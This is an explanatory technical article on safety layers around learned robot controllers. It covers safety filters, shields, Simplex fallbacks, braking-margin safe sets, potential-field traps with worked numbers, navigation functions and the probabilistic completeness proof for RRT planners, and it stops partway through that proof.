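# Safety Shields and Outer-Layer Planners for Learned Robot Controllers

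## What a layer around a learned robot controller can promise

An outer layer is a component that engineers put around a learned controller to constrain, correct, direct or replace it. The learned controller, which roboticists call a policy, is a neural network that maps observations to robot actions. These networks can fold laundry and make espresso, tasks that are very hard to program by hand. But they can have several billion parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters what the robot will do in a kitchen that wasn't in the training data. An outer layer might be a route planner, a formula that corrects each motor command, or a routine that applies the brakes. Because it is far simpler than the network, engineers can often prove some of its properties.

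The guarantees these layers can offer are narrower than the word "safe" suggests. A typical theorem is about a mathematical model of the robot, so it applies to the real robot only as far as the model matches it. The theorem also usually covers whether the robot avoids harm, but not whether it completes its task.

### How a policy comes about, and what it does at each step

Engineers train policies in two ways, often one after the other. In imitation learning, people operate the robot by remote control while a computer records what the cameras showed and what the operators did. Training then adjusts the network until the recorded actions become as probable as possible. In the notation of *RL²-VLA* (2026), slightly simplified, it maximises

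E[ log π(A | o, ℓ) ],

where π is the policy, o the observation, ℓ the written instruction, A the sequence of actions that the operator took next, and E the average over all recordings. Collisions do not appear in this formula. If the operators rarely hit anything, the policy will rarely hit anything either, as long as the robot stays near situations that the operators visited. Small errors can carry it away from them, and out there the recordings offer no guidance.

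In reinforcement learning, a robot practices a task and receives a numerical reward rₜ at each step t. Training increases the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, used a very sparse reward, with a person marking each attempt as a success (1) or a failure (0). Within a few hours, this training raised the success rate of a policy first trained by imitation from 20% to 65% on a difficult screw-insertion task. Under that reward, an arm that scrapes the housing but still inserts the screw receives full marks. Engineers can subtract points for collisions, which makes them rarer, but the objective is still an average, so a policy can score well despite an occasional bad crash.

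Much of the current work concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Engineers build them on a network pretrained on web images and text, so some knowledge of objects such as mugs and drawers carries over to the robot. At each step, the model receives the current images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and outputs an action chunk, which is a sequence of H future actions (Kadam and Parsa, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). In the model that Xu and colleagues use, a chunk holds 50 actions and covers one second. The robot executes perhaps the first 20 without a new image and then computes the next chunk. During those 0.4 seconds, a hand that enters the scene just after the last image was taken has no effect on the arm's motion. Real-time chunking, a newer method, computes the next chunk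 while the current one runs. This removes the pauses between chunks, but the actions due before the new chunk is ready stay fixed. Some delay therefore remains, so a layer that has to react to people should run faster than the network.

Kadam and Parsa list several success rates between 97% and 99% on LIBERO, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks and the most widely reported benchmark in the field. They also report that some high scorers are brittle. OpenVLA and π0, two well-known models that score above 90% on the standard scenes, fell to 0% on LIBERO-PRO, a test suite that moves the objects slightly from their training positions. Newer systems have narrowed that gap. The model NEO-VLA reached 89.7% on LIBERO-Plus, a different set of perturbed scenes, according to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), a news report from November. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports 87.0% on LIBERO-PRO for a general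 coding agent that operates the robot through its software interface, without a learned robot policy. Scores are lower on unfamiliar tasks. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five generalist models, without task-specific training, on tasks that require everyday common sense, and none exceeded 30% on any task. These success rates don't measure whether the arm struck something on the way.

### Why a proof about the network would not settle it

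An alternative to adding an outer layer is to verify the network itself. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports that formal verification tools remain effective only for small, low-dimensional networks, so it leaves the large model unverified and certifies a small, separate safety module. Even if these tools worked on large networks, verifying the network would establish less about the robot than one might hope.

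A verifier needs a property to check, typically of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them. The network's input, however, is pixels. A small colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and nobody knows how to write down the set of such images in which a hand is within 20 cm of the gripper. Even the set of all possible inputs is hard to define, because not every array of that size is a valid picture of the real world, as *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) notes. A verifier that covers every array will probably find a violation in meaningless noise, while one that covers too few may miss a realistic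 image that causes a violation.

Collisions happen outside the network. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) separates open-loop verification, which relates a network's inputs to its outputs, from closed-loop verification, which checks whether a system controlled by the network moves in a way that meets a safety property. Ruling out collisions requires closed-loop verification because each action moves the arm, which changes the next image and therefore the next action. To prove anything about this loop, one needs equations for the arm, the objects it might hit and the camera, but no such equations exist for cameras.

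Researchers get around this by replacing the camera with a second network that generates an image from the state of the system. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that joining the image generator to the controller forms a single network whose input is a handful of state variables, and that closed-loop verification tools exist for such networks. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this method to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the generator an extra random input, because the same state can look different under other light or weather. With this method, the guarantee is only as strong as the generator, as the 2021 paper acknowledges.

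Every safety proof relies on a model of the robot and its surroundings, whichever component the proof covers. An outer layer has the advantage that its model can be small. The layer can also stay in use after the policy changes. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its on-device VLA model adapts to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. Each such adaptation would invalidate a proof about particular network weights.

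### States, safe sets and a braking car

The model first represents the position of an arm with N joints as a single point in an N-dimensional configuration space, where each coordinate is a joint angle. Obstacles in the room become forbidden regions of that space, and planning a motion means moving the point through the remaining free space. *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez et al., 2026) notes that the border of the forbidden regions has no simple formula and that a small change in the room can alter the configuration space considerably.

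Configuration leaves out speed. The state x includes it, and for an arm consists of the joint angles and the joint velocities. Control theorists often describe the motion of the state by

x' = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x' is the rate of change of x, u is the action, f(x) is the change that would occur with u = 0, and g(x) determines what the action adds.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at speed v, and d is its distance from the wall, so that x = (d, v). The action u is the acceleration, and full braking gives u = −b. Then d' = −v and v' = u, or in the notation above, f(x) = (−v, 0) and g(x) = (0, 1). "Not in collision now" means d > 0. At 20 m/s, with b = 8 m/s², the car needs v²/(2b) = 25 metres to stop. If it is still moving at 20 m/s ten metres from the wall, it is not in collision, but no available action can prevent a collision. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at about 15 m/s.

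The condition worth having is h(x) = d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0, that is, enough room left to stop. Under full braking,

h' = d' − v·v'/b = −v + v = 0,

so the margin h stays constant while the car slows down, and a car that starts to brake with h ≥ 0 comes to rest without passing through the wall. A set with this property is forward invariant. In the definition of *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a set is forward invariant under a policy if every trajectory that starts in the set and follows the policy stays there for all later times, and it is controlled invariant if some policy achieves this.

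*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the two conditions on the car separate names. The constraint set contains the states that would be acceptable if the controller had no limits, here all states with d ≥ 0. The safe set is the subset of those states that are safe given what the actual brakes can do. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* uses "safe set" for the larger set, so a claim that a robot "stays in the safe set" is worth checking against the paper's definition. The set that matters for a proof is one inside which some available controller can keep the robot indefinitely.

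The calculation above assumes a value for b, the braking deceleration. If the road is wet and the brakes can decelerate the car at only 4 m/s², the calculation is still mathematically correct, but the car that began to brake 25 metres from the wall hits it at 14 m/s. Delay also makes a collision more likely. If the brake command comes 0.4 seconds late, the car travels another 8 metres before it starts to brake. The robot of Xu and colleagues executes 20 actions in that time.

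The safe set also depends on which manoeuvre engineers assume, since a car that can no longer stop might still swerve. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) illustrates this with a point mass in a plane and three fixed manoeuvres: full braking, full acceleration to one side and full acceleration to the other. Each manoeuvre's safe set contains only the states from which that manoeuvre keeps the point mass safe, and an outer layer that tries all three can use the union of these sets. A state outside a computed safe set may therefore be survivable, but a cautious layer will still keep the robot out of it.

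### A parked robot is safe

Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that nothing forbidden ever happens, from liveness, which means that the robot eventually reaches its goal. A car that never leaves the garage keeps h ≥ 0 forever, so it is safe, but it never reaches its goal. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* treats "avoid" and "reach" as two properties with separate formulas. Safety engineers sometimes define safety more broadly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* counts mission failure among the losses that safety is supposed to exclude, so under its definition the parked car is not safe. This definition is reasonable, but it hides a conflict that designers of outer layers face all the time, which is that any layer able to stop the robot can also keep it from ever reaching its goal.

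A collision is also easier to confirm than a failure to reach the goal. It happens at a definite moment and shows up in a recording, whereas nobody can prove from a finite recording that a robot will never reach its goal, because a stopped robot might start moving again a minute later. Experimenters therefore set a time limit and count what the robot has finished by then.

Safe success is the share of trials in which a robot completes the task without any safety violation. It can fall even when a filter eliminates collisions. Suppose a policy completes 80 of 100 trials safely and collides in the other 20. If a filter prevents every collision by freezing the arm in 50 trials, safe success falls from 80% to 50%. Kadam and Parsa cite a figure of this type for AsyncVLA, a navigation model that reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85% of trials. The other 15% could be collisions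 or failures to reach the goal. Collisions are worse for pedestrians, so it helps to have both failure counts as well.

### Above the policy, before the motors, or beside it

A planner sits above the policy and decides where the robot should go next, or which subtask comes next, but leaves the movement to the policy. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes a current example from Google, a model that plans multi-step tasks and hands motor execution to a VLA model below it. That planner is itself learned. Classical planners instead search the configuration space, and some come with a proof that the search will find a path if one exists. The proof does not guarantee that the policy will follow the path, and the planner has no influence on the motors between waypoints.

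A filter or a shield sits between the policy and the motors. It receives the action the policy proposes, called the nominal action, and either passes it on or intervenes. A safety filter changes the action as little as its safety condition allows. This is often a barrier condition, which limits how fast a margin like h may shrink. A shield blocks or replaces actions after which the robot could no longer be kept safe, though some authors also call filters shields. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes safety filters as independent of the control policy, so engineers can replace the network and keep the filter. Every command passes through this layer, which makes it the natural place for a strong safety guarantee. Progress is harder to guarantee, because a filter that checks one command at a time does not plan a route and may hold the robot in front of an obstacle that a planner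 would have gone around.

In the Simplex architecture, a fallback controller runs alongside the policy and takes over when a monitor flags the situation as too risky. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built this for a small rover and for a pendulum that balances on a rotating arm. Their neural controller runs in a software domain that they treat as untrustworthy, and the monitor and fallback run in an isolated one. The monitor must switch while the fallback can still save the robot, which for the car means no later than h = 0. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues mathematically estimated the region of states where recovery is still possible. The fallback usually abandons the task, so progress depends on whether and when the monitor returns control to the network.

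### What "verified" can mean

Authors use "verified", "certified" and "safe" for evidence of very different strength. The calculation for the braking car is a proof on paper that covers infinitely many states, which testing cannot do. But the algebra may contain a mistake, and the proof assumes that the brakes respond at every instant, while a robot's computer issues commands at intervals.

In a machine-checked proof, a proof assistant checks every step of the argument. For a solver certificate, a solver establishes that no counterexample exists within the stated bounds. Both methods verify the algebra, but Zheng and colleagues write that one still has to trust the specification and the checker. For example, if the specification assumes b = 8, the verified theorem applies only to dry roads.

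Statistical bounds come from trials. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* reports success rates with credible intervals, which are ranges that contain the true rate with a stated probability given the results. Collision rates can be bounded the same way. If a robot completes 100 independent trials without a collision, and all collision rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the true rate is below 2.9% with 95% probability. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 collision-free trials. The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. For example, even a correct, tight interval around OpenVLA's score on the standard LIBERO scenes would not have predicted its score once the objects had moved.

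A measured rate is the bare count, which is what most robot experiments report. By the calculation just given, no collisions in 20 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 13%.

Methods with the same label can rest on different grades of evidence. *Pre-VLA* (2026) uses "runtime verification" for a lightweight check of action chunks before the robot executes them, whereas Zheng and colleagues use it for evaluating a system's execution against a formally specified property. Many systems also combine grades of evidence. The work on the taxiing aircraft proved a property of the controller and its image generator, then measured, on a set of images, how much of the range of plausible camera pictures the generator covers. The proof is therefore no stronger as evidence about a real aircraft than that measurement.

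## A potential field that stops the robot in front of a gap

An artificial potential field steers a robot as if the goal pulled it and the obstacles pushed it away. It is one of the oldest methods for avoiding collisions in real time, and its arithmetic is simple enough that a reader can work out by hand where it fails. It typically fails when the pull and the pushes cancel before the robot reaches the goal. The robot then stops safely in front of an opening it could have driven through.

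### Khatib's field of forces

In the early 1980s, robots relied on path planners to avoid collisions, but these planners took far longer to compute a path than a robot arm takes to respond. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, moved collision avoidance into the fast loop that commands the motors. His controller ran 225 times per second and steered an industrial arm around moving obstacles that a vision system tracked.

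The method assigns a number U(x), the potential, to every position x, and the robot moves in the direction in which U falls fastest. The potential has two parts. The attractive part grows with the distance from the goal:

U_att(x) = ½ K_att |x − x_goal|².

The repulsive part depends on ρ(x), the distance from the robot to the surface of the obstacle:

U_rep(x) = ½ K_rep (1/ρ(x) − 1/ρ₀)² if ρ(x) ≤ ρ₀, and 0 otherwise.

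The engineer chooses the gains K_att and K_rep, and the obstacle has no effect beyond the range ρ₀. U_rep grows without limit as the robot approaches the obstacle's surface. For several obstacles, Khatib added their repulsive potentials. He protected the whole arm by applying the repulsive force to the point on each link closest to the obstacle.

Khatib's arm had mass, so he used the downhill direction as a force and added damping. Much of the later analysis drops the mass and lets the robot take on any commanded velocity at once:

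x' = −∇U_att(x) − ∇U_rep(x),

where the gradient ∇U is the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. The attractive term is easy: −∇U_att = K_att (x_goal − x), a velocity straight towards the goal. For the repulsive term, take a round obstacle with centre c and radius r, so that ρ(x) = |x − c| − r. This distance increases fastest when the robot moves directly away from the centre, and then by one metre per metre, so ∇ρ = (x − c)/|x − c|. The chain rule gives

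−∇U_rep = K_rep · (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) · (1/ρ²) · (x − c)/|x − c|,

which is a push directly away from the obstacle.

The direction is worth checking because a widely used comparison has it wrong. *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2020) prints x − x_goal instead of x − c, where c is the obstacle's centre. A robot that followed the printed formula would head for the goal faster the closer it came to an obstacle. *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields and Safety Filters* (Li and Sun, 2024) uses x − c.

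### Two round obstacles and a gap of 40 centimetres

Suppose a point robot moves along the x-axis from the left towards a goal at (3, 0). Two round obstacles of radius 0.5 have their centres at (0, 0.7) and (0, −0.7). Lengths are in metres, and the two gains and ρ₀ all equal 1. The gap between the obstacles is 0.4 wide, so the straight path along the axis to the goal is clear and stays at least 0.2 from either surface.

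At x = −0.794, the robot is 1.059 from each obstacle's centre and 0.559 from its surface. The goal pulls the robot to the right with strength 3 + 0.794 = 3.79. Each obstacle pushes it with strength (1/0.559 − 1)/0.559² = 2.53. About 75% of that push points backwards along the axis, and the sideways parts of the two pushes cancel. Together the obstacles push back with 2 × 0.75 × 2.53 = 3.79, so the robot stops.

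The robot's ability to get away again depends on the second derivatives of U at that point, which measure how sharply the potential curves upwards in each direction. They are about 21 along the x-axis and 15 along the y-axis, and the mixed derivative is zero by symmetry. Both are positive, so the potential rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If someone nudges the robot one centimetre sideways, it moves back to within about half a millimetre of the point in 0.2 seconds.

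If the obstacle is instead a single disc of radius 0.5 at the origin, directly between the robot and the goal, and the other values stay the same, the forces balance at x = −1, where the pull and the push are both 4. The second derivative of the potential there is 33 along the x-axis and −3 along the y-axis, so the point is a saddle. The potential rises ahead of the robot and behind it but falls to both sides. A sideways displacement of one millimetre grows about twentyfold in the first second, and the robot slides around the disc. The balance point is unstable sideways for any single round obstacle, because the sideways second derivative there is −K_att · L/D, which is always negative. Here L is the distance from the obstacle's centre to the goal, and D is the distance from the centre to the robot.

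With two obstacles, moving away from one brings the robot closer to the other, which turns the saddle into a trap. To get through the gap, the robot would have to climb from a potential of 7.8 at the trap to 20.5 in the middle of the gap. The easiest way out is around the outside of either obstacle, over a saddle where the potential is only 8.8. If random kicks freed the robot, it would therefore probably go around the obstacles instead of through the gap.

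Engineers can get the robot through the gap by changing the settings, but each change has a drawback. With ρ₀ = 0.2, the obstacles exert no force on the axis and the robot drives straight through at 3 m/s. At that speed, a robot that first reacts to a surface 0.2 metres away would have to brake at 22.5 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity, to avoid hitting it. Khatib advised choosing ρ₀ according to the robot's speed and its ability to slow down, which rules out such a short range for a fast robot. If ρ₀ stays at 1, the repulsive gain has to fall below about 0.09. The robot would also get through if the goal were about 36 metres away instead of 3, because the attraction grows with distance. Whether a robot using this method can pass through a gap therefore depends on the settings and the distance to the goal as well as the gap's width.

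Singletary and colleagues' simulation shows the same sensitivity. Their robot started at (0, 0) and headed for (3, 5), and it had to stay at least 0.5 metres away from two points at (1, 2) and (2.5, 3). With both gains at 1, the robot reached the goal for ρ₀ = 1 and ρ₀ = 0.25. They report that it got stuck in a local minimum at ρ₀ = 0.5 and began to oscillate at ρ₀ = 0.1.

The stall at ρ₀ = 0.5 may come from the simulation code, because with the correct gradient the layout has saddles but no local minimum apart from the goal. Oscillation is impossible in the exact equations, since U can only fall along the robot's path and the robot can never return to a place it has left. But a computer updates the velocity at intervals, and at ρ₀ = 0.1 the push rises so steeply at the edge of the obstacle's range that a simple simulation overshoots unless its time step is below 0.2 milliseconds. Even Khatib's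 fast controller sent commands only every 4.4 milliseconds.

Singletary and colleagues also tested a real drone, which gives better evidence about gaps. The drone had to fly to a point five metres ahead through a doorway, using only its own sensors. They used a newer repulsive formula, which they had tuned in simulation until the oscillations disappeared in practical cases. The drone got through a doorway 1 metre wide but not one of 0.7 metres. With a barrier filter, which limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, the same drone flew through both. One of the team, Aaron Ames, helped invent such filters, so the comparison is not neutral, although it was the potential field that they tuned.

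### What Koren and Borenstein found on a 125-kilogram robot

By 1991, one group with years of practical experience had given up on potential fields. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, had built a fast version for a wheeled robot called CARMEL, which weighed about 125 kg and drove at up to 0.8 m/s. It divided the floor into cells of 10 by 10 cm, and every cell that probably contained an obstacle pushed the robot away. They list four problems that they consider inherent in the method, whatever the implementation:

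1. The robot gets trapped in local minima, for example inside a U-shaped obstacle.
2. It does not pass between closely spaced obstacles, such as the two sides of a door frame.
3. It oscillates when it drives alongside an obstacle.
4. It oscillates in narrow passages.

The second problem is the gap from the worked example. Koren and Borenstein explain that the pushes from the two door posts add up to a force that points straight away from the opening. Whether the robot keeps approaching or turns away depends on the strength of the goal's pull.

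The two kinds of oscillation come from delay. CARMEL computed a new steering command every 0.065 seconds, and its steering needed about 0.3 seconds to respond. By the time the robot had turned away from one wall, it was already too close to the other. For a robot in the middle of a corridor, Koren and Borenstein derive the stability condition

Lⁿ⁺¹ > 2n Wⁿ V (T + τ) f,

where L measures the width of the corridor, W is the width of the robot, V its speed, T the time between commands, τ the response time of the steering, and f the strength of the repulsion relative to the attraction. The exponent n, which they set to 2, determines how quickly the push fades with distance. At n = 2, a robot that drives twice as fast needs a corridor about 26% wider.

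Koren and Borenstein tested this by having the left wall of a corridor jut out slightly after four metres. In a wide corridor, CARMEL adjusted its path smoothly. In a narrow one, it began to swing from side to side and eventually hit the wall. Potential fields can therefore also fail to prevent collisions, even though the repulsive potential is infinite at every surface. The walls were virtual, because they switched off the sonar and entered the obstacles by hand to make the runs repeatable, but the robot's motion and delays were real, which matters more here. They add that most researchers worked in simulation or with slow robots, where these oscillations do not appear.

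Some of the four problems are more fundamental than others. Oscillation depends on speed and delay, so faster electronics reduce it. Traps come from the potential itself, and mathematicians were already working on potentials without them.

### Potentials with a single minimum

*Exact robot navigation using cost functions* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1988) defines a navigation function as a potential with four properties. It is smooth (strictly, analytic). Its only minimum is at the goal. At every other balance point, its second derivatives are non-degenerate, which excludes flat spots. It reaches its maximum value, 1, all along the borders of the free space and nowhere else, so a robot that moves downhill cannot reach a border. *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (2026) still uses the same idea of a single minimum at the goal and a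 uniform maximum on the border.

Rimon and Koditschek constructed such a function for a round workspace with any number of round obstacles that do not touch. Let d be the distance from the robot to the goal. Let β be the product of one factor per border: R² − |x|² for the outer wall of radius R, and |x − c|² − r² for each obstacle. So β is positive in free space and zero on every border. The navigation function is

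φ = d² / (d²ᵏ + β)^(1/k).

The function φ is 0 at the goal and 1 wherever β = 0. The engineer must choose the exponent k, a whole number. By the theorem, for every valid arrangement of obstacles there is a number N such that φ is a navigation function for all k ≥ N.

The reason is visible in the condition for a balance point, which works out as

k = d · |∇β| / (2β).

At any fixed distance from the borders, β cannot be arbitrarily small, so the right-hand side has an upper limit. Once k exceeds that limit, no balance point can exist there. Raising k therefore moves the unwanted balance points closer to the surfaces of the obstacles. Very close to a surface, the robot faces one round obstacle and the potential decreases to the side, as in the single-disc case, so the balance point is a saddle.

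This works for the gap of 40 centimetres. In a round workspace of radius 5, centred on the origin and enclosing the two obstacles, a robot on the x-axis still stops in a local minimum at about x = −0.69 when k = 7. With k = 8, the axis has no balance point before the goal, and the robot drives through. (The theorem covers the whole workspace, so it may require a larger k.) If someone moves the obstacles closer together, leaving a gap of 10 centimetres, k has to be at least 15. The right exponent thus depends on the exact position of the obstacles, and a value that worked before may create a local minimum after an obstacle moves.

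A better formula cannot remove the saddles. If a robot is to the left of a round obstacle and the goal is on the right, it passes above the obstacle from some starting points and below it from others. A smooth field sends neighbouring starting points along neighbouring paths, so there must be a line between the two groups from which the robot can pass on neither side. The number of saddles follows from topology. In a flat workspace with M obstacles, a potential that is highest along all borders and has no peaks in between has M − 1 more saddles than minima. For two obstacles, a navigation function therefore has one minimum and two saddles. Khatib's potential in the worked example has two minima, the goal and the trap, and three saddles.

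Rimon and Koditschek therefore claim convergence from almost all starting points and point out that no smooth field can do better. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, such as a curve in the plane, so a robot placed at random has zero probability of starting on it. A robot that starts close to the curve still reaches the goal, but it may move slowly near the saddle first.

The proof assumes that the position and size of every obstacle are known exactly and that the goal is reachable. In a follow-up paper, *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, Rimon and Koditschek (1990) extended the construction to more complicated shapes by using a change of coordinates that turns each obstacle into a disc. They call the assumption of perfect prior information "obviously unrealistic". The computation can also grow exponentially with the number of joints.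 For an arm, the obstacles have to be described in configuration space, where their borders have no simple formula, so the method is much better suited to a wheeled robot in a mapped building than to an arm in a kitchen. A practical advantage is that the gradient of φ stays bounded, whereas Khatib's repulsive force grows without limit near a surface, beyond what any motor can supply.

Other researchers have relaxed some of these conditions. A harmonic potential needs no exponent. Its value at each point is the average of the values on any small circle around that point, so it cannot have a local minimum, which would have to be lower than all its neighbours. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* uses this to remove local minima even in cluttered surroundings, but the surroundings still have to be known. Loizou's *Navigation Functions in Topologically Complex 3-D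 Workspaces* uses a harmonic potential to build navigation functions for complicated three-dimensional workspaces without tuning. The controller in Farivarnejad's *Local Navigation Like Functions for Safe Robot Navigation in Bounded Domains* (2024) needs no map, only the robot's own position and heading and the nearest point of each obstacle within sensor range. But the obstacles must be convex, which excludes the U-shaped traps, and the robot must be able to take on any velocity instantly.

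### Getting out of a trap

Many engineers keep the simple potential and add an escape rule. Once the robot has stopped short of the goal, it might follow the edge of the obstacle for a while or make a few random moves. These rules often work, but they aren't guaranteed to, and Koren and Borenstein found that they tend to produce roundabout paths. On CARMEL they replaced the rules with a global path planner, which computed a new path whenever the robot got trapped.

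Khatib anticipated this problem, writing that local minima can occur in a cluttered environment and that escape procedures would not remove the limitation, because the method uses only local information about the surroundings. He meant a planner, which can search past a trap, to supply a series of intermediate goals, and the potential field to handle the motion between them. In the worked example, a single intermediate goal in the middle of the gap would not help, because the pull towards it is even weaker than the pull towards the original goal. The planner would have to supply closely spaced waypoints that lead the robot around the outside, or command a lower repulsive gain near the gap.

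### Adding the push to a learned policy

To use a potential field as an outer layer, an engineer can drop the attractive term and let the policy take its place:

u = u_policy − ∇U_rep.

If the robot takes on the velocity u at once and the obstacle stands still, this gives a safety guarantee. With K_rep = ρ₀ = 1 and a policy that never commands more than 1 m/s, the push exceeds the policy's command as soon as the robot is closer than 0.68 metres, so a robot that starts further away never gets closer than that. Such a layer is useless for a robot that has to pick up a cup from a table, because it keeps the robot 68 centimetres from the table. A smaller gain and a shorter range shrink the forbidden zone, but the robot then reacts later and more abruptly.

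The push depends only on the robot's position, so it also acts when no correction is needed. An arm moving away from an obstacle receives the same push as one about to hit it. With the values above, the layer adds 4 m/s half a metre from a wall, even to a motion that may have been parallel to the wall. A safety filter would leave that motion unchanged. Singletary and colleagues point out this difference and prove that a repulsive potential yields the kind of barrier function such filters use. Unnecessary corrections are a particular problem for a learned policy because they carry the robot into situations that its training data may not contain.

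The theory of minima and saddles no longer applies either. A neural network's output is generally not the gradient of any potential, so no quantity has to decrease along the robot's path. The robot can stall wherever the policy and the push cancel, as it did in front of the gap, but it can also keep circling.

Inertia undermines the safety guarantee. No repulsive formula can shorten the braking distance v²/(2b) from the introduction. The range ρ₀ must exceed that distance by some margin, because the repulsion starts from zero at the edge of the range. Singletary and colleagues simulated a robot with inertia that tried to follow the velocities from Khatib's formula. With ρ₀ = 1 and ρ₀ = 2, it stayed safe but oscillated in front of the first obstacle. With ρ₀ = 0.5, it stopped oscillating but came closer to the obstacles than permitted. Their barrier filter also ignored inertia in this test,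 and it failed to keep the robot safe at the most permissive of its three settings.

A speed limit has a similar effect when the obstacle moves. If a person walks towards an arm faster than the arm can retreat, the computed push grows very large and the arm backs away at its top speed, but the person still collides with it.

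## A random-tree planner and the proof that it finds a path

A robot that has stopped in front of a gap needs a route, and Khatib expected a planner to supply one. Engineers could search a grid laid over the configuration space, but with 50 values per joint, the grid for a six-joint arm has 15.6 billion points. Sampling-based planners instead pick configurations at random and check only those for collisions. The best known is the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), which LaValle and Kuffner introduced in the late 1990s. If a path with some clearance from obstacles exists, the probability that RRT finds a path tends to 1 as it draws more samples. The proof takes about a page and also gives a sufficient number of samples. For a robot arm, this number is too large to be useful, though such planners often work well in practice.

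### How the tree grows

The simplest version is for a robot that can move in a straight line between any two nearby configurations. *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation* (Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues, 2018) presents it in nine lines. The inputs are the start x_init, a goal region, the number of iterations k and a maximum step length η.

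1. Create a tree that contains only the point x_init.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 8 k times.
3. Draw a configuration x_rand uniformly at random from the whole space, including the parts inside obstacles.
4. Find x_near, the point of the tree that is closest to x_rand.
5. Move from x_near straight towards x_rand, by at most η, and call the end point x_new.
6. Check the segment from x_near to x_new for collisions. If there is one, skip lines 7 and 8.
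7. Add x_new to the tree.
8. Add an edge from x_near to x_new.
9. Return the tree.

Suppose the tree consists of the single point (0.1, 0.1), η is 0.1, and the sample is (0.7, 0.9). The sample is exactly 1 away, so the new point lies a tenth of the way along, at (0.16, 0.18). Every added point has one edge that leads back towards the start. Once a point lies in the goal region, the planner finds the path by following these edges back to the start.

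Points at the tree's outer edge are often the closest ones to large unexplored areas, so line 4 selects them most often and the tree spreads quickly. The trap that stopped the potential-field robot does not stop the tree, because a blocked segment uses up only one iteration and samples elsewhere in the room keep extending the tree in other directions.

A probabilistic roadmap (PRM) uses random samples to build a network that the robot can reuse. The planner draws many configurations, discards those in collision, and joins neighbouring ones when the motion between them is free. To answer a query, it connects the start and goal to the network and searches for the shortest route. Caron, Pham and Nakamura (2015), in *Completeness of Randomized Kinodynamic Planners with State-based Steering*, explain that a roadmap connects each sample to all its neighbours and serves many start-goal pairs, whereas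 an RRT connects each sample to one point and answers one query. The motion along an edge is usually a straight line, although in some newer roadmaps a learned policy drives the robot from one point to the next.

### What the theorem promises

A planning problem consists of the free space, the start and the goal region. The clearance of a path is the largest δ for which a ball of radius δ around every point of the path lies in free space. An RRT is probabilistically complete if, for every problem that has a path with positive clearance,

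Pr[the tree has reached the goal region after k iterations] → 1 as k → ∞.

The probability is over the planner's random samples for a fixed problem. The statement therefore covers every solvable problem of this kind, even very difficult ones, but it gives no limit on how long the planner may take. It does not cover a passage exactly as wide as the robot, where the clearance is zero and random samples have zero probability of landing on the only line through.

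Completeness is a stronger property than probabilistic completeness. *Conditional density growth CDG model* defines a complete algorithm as one that always finishes, and either finds a solution or reports that none exists. It adds that probabilistic completeness provides no information about how fast a planner covers the configuration space. The 2018 proof partly addresses this by bounding the probability of failure after any given number of samples.

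### The proof

Kleinbort and colleagues take the configuration space to be a d-dimensional cube of side 1 and assume that some path with positive clearance, which need not be known, leads from the start to the centre of the goal region. Let L be the path's length, and let ν be the smallest of the path's clearance, the radius of the goal region and the step length η. Place points x₀, x₁, …, x_m along the path at intervals of ν/5, which takes m = 5L/ν steps, and draw a ball of radius ν/5 around each point. The first ball contains the start. The proof tracks how far the tree has advanced along this chain of balls.

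The central lemma is that if the tree has a point x′ in ball i and the next sample x_rand lands in ball i + 1, then the planner connects the sample to the tree. The route from x′ to x_rand through the centres xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ has three legs, each at most ν/5 long, so x′ is within 3ν/5 of x_rand. The planner may connect the sample to a different point x_near, but only if x_near is at least as close, so it is also within 3ν/5 of x_rand.

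The sample is at most 2ν/5 from xᵢ. The two distances add up to at most ν, so x_near is within ν of xᵢ, which is why the proof divides ν by five. Both ends of the segment from x_near to x_rand therefore lie in the ball of radius ν around xᵢ, and so does the whole segment, because a ball is convex. The ball contains no obstacle, because the path's clearance is at least ν. The segment is also shorter than η, so the planner reaches the sample in one step and the tree now has a point in ball i + 1.

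The rest is counting. The probability p that a sample lands in one particular ball is the volume of that ball. Each iteration therefore advances the tree by one ball with probability at least p, and after m such successes the tree has reached the goal. The probability of failure after k iterations is at most the probability of fewer than m successes in k independent trials:

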